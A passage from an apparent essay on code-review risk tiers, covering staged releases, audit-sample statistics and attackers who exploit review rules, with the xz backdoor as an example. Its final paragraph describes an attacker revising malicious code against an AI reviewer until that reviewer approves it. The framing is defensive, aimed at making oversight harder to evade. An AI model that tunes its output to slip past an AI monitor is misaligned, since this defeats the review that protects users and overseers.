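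This is why Rewind requires a person to review changes to its approval rules. The same protection should cover everything else that affects the decision, including a classifier's instructions, its thresholds and the choice of AI model. Before adopting a new rule, a company can apply the old and new versions to its last 1,000 changes and have someone read the ones that would move to a lower tier. That person will probably notice a refund change in the list more easily than they would notice a mistake by reading the rule.

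Automated checkers also need testing, as the bug in CrowdStrike's validator shows. A company can give a checker deliberately faulty files and confirm that it rejects them. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists upgraded tests among the company's remedies, including automated tests for all existing templates that its rapid updates depend on.

Carefully reviewing a rule can't show whether the assumptions behind it are true. Boeing could have applied its hazard categories perfectly and still reached the wrong rating, because its assumptions about pilots were wrong.

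### Releasing in stages

If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped when they crashed, it would have brought down about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. This kind of staged release is especially useful against wrong labels because it can work even if everyone believes the change is safe, so a company should use it for low-risk changes too. CrowdStrike has since added stages and further checks to the release of its rapid updates.

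Being able to undo a release is also valuable, but it has limits. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes. By then, many of the affected computers could not start up properly to receive the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. A company should therefore test whether it can still undo a change after it has failed in the worst way.

Staged release also misses rare faults. Suppose an update has a fault that crashes one computer in 10,000 each day, and a company first tries the update on 1,000 computers for an hour. The expected number of crashes in the trial is about 0.004, so the trial will almost certainly miss the fault. On ten million computers, the same fault would cause about 1,000 crashes a day.

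Faults that cause no visible failure are worse still. Heartbleed could have passed through any number of rollout stages, because the affected servers kept working normally. Restoring the old version also can't recover leaked passwords. Somebody has to examine the code or attack it in a test to find faults like these.

### How much an audit sample can show

A random audit sample gives a company direct evidence about code that it would otherwise leave unread.

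Suppose a fraction p of the unread changes is defective. The chance that n randomly chosen changes are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the reviewers find no defects, the company can be 95% confident that p is below the value that makes this chance equal to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about −ln(0.05)/n, or roughly 3/n.

The table applies this rule to the 331,720 changes that Meta's RADAR had landed, and assumes that each audit takes ten minutes.

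| Audits with no defects | Defect rate is probably below | Defective changes this still allows | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | About 3,300 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 330 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 33 | 5,000 hours |

If 300 audits find no defects, the unread code could still contain anywhere from zero to about 3,300 defective changes, because 3/n is an upper limit on the defect rate, not an estimate of it. A manager who hears only that the audits found nothing might wrongly conclude that the unread code is safe. If the reviewers find one defect in 300 changes, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

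The rule also assumes that reviewers find every defect in the changes they read, which they don't. If they find only half, 300 clean audits put the limit at 2%, or about 6,600 changes. A company can estimate how many defects its reviewers miss by mixing in some changes with known defects. This also helps keep reviewers alert, but the company needs to make sure nobody can merge these changes by mistake.

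A random sample of changes can miss a badly mislabelled component. If the sales report accounts for 0.2% of low-risk changes, there is about a 55% chance that a sample of 300 will include none of them. So the company should also sample components, and have someone check what each one can reach and what would happen if it failed. This can reveal a wrong label even when the code has no bugs.

Audits can also correct the records from which a risk model learns. If reviewers audit a random 5% of low-risk changes, each defect they find represents about 20 in the whole group and can carry 20 times the weight in training. In the earlier example, they would audit 500 of the 10,000 low-risk changes and find about five of the 100 defects, if they missed none in the sample. That would suggest a total of about 100, much closer to the truth than the 20 in the company's records. The estimate would be rough,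 since chance could easily produce two or eight defects instead of five, but it would improve as the company collected more audits.

### When somebody exploits the labels

Statistics from audit samples apply to accidental defects, but an attacker can study the review rules and insert harmful code where nobody looks. A company that has never found a serious defect in its low-risk code therefore has very little evidence about whether someone will deliberately put one there.

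In March 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor, a hidden way into computers, in xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Whoever planted it had spent more than two years earning the trust of the project, which had a single overworked maintainer. The engineer found it largely by luck, while investigating why logins were taking about half a second too long.

Suppose an attacker could make $1 million from a flaw in the shop's payment code, but reviewers read every change there and would catch 90% of deliberate flaws. The attacker's expected gain is then $100,000. A flaw in the sales report would be worth only $150,000, but nobody reads changes to the report, so the attacker will choose it. If reviewers read a random 37% of changes to the report and catch 90% of the deliberate flaws in the changes they read, the expected gain there falls to about $100,000, and the report is no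 longer the better target.

The rule of equal returns gave the sales report no review time because it treated defects as accidents whose probability does not depend on where reviewers look, but an attacker can choose to put a defect where they are not looking. Better barriers between the report and the payment code would make the report less valuable to an attacker, so the shop could review fewer changes to the report.

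The shop has to choose which changes to read unpredictably. If it always reads the first 37 each month, an attacker can wait and submit the thirty-eighth. The shop should select changes only after their authors have submitted the final versions, and it should keep a record of withdrawn changes. Without that record, someone could withdraw a change each time it was selected and resubmit it until it wasn't.

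Even a low rate of inspection can be a problem for an attacker who needs many changes. If a company inspects 5% of changes and catches half of the harmful ones it inspects, a single harmful change has a 2.5% chance of discovery. An attack that takes 20 such changes has about a 40% chance of discovery. This may deter someone who has spent two years building a reputation, because discovery would destroy it. It will deter someone with disposable accounts much less, so the company should also limit which changes newcomers can merge without review.

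Deliberate flaws may be harder to recognise than accidental ones. An attacker with access to the same AI reviewer can also keep revising the code until the reviewer approves it. The company should therefore vary how it checks changes as well as which ones it selects, sometimes using another company's model and sometimes an expert who asks why the change is necessary.
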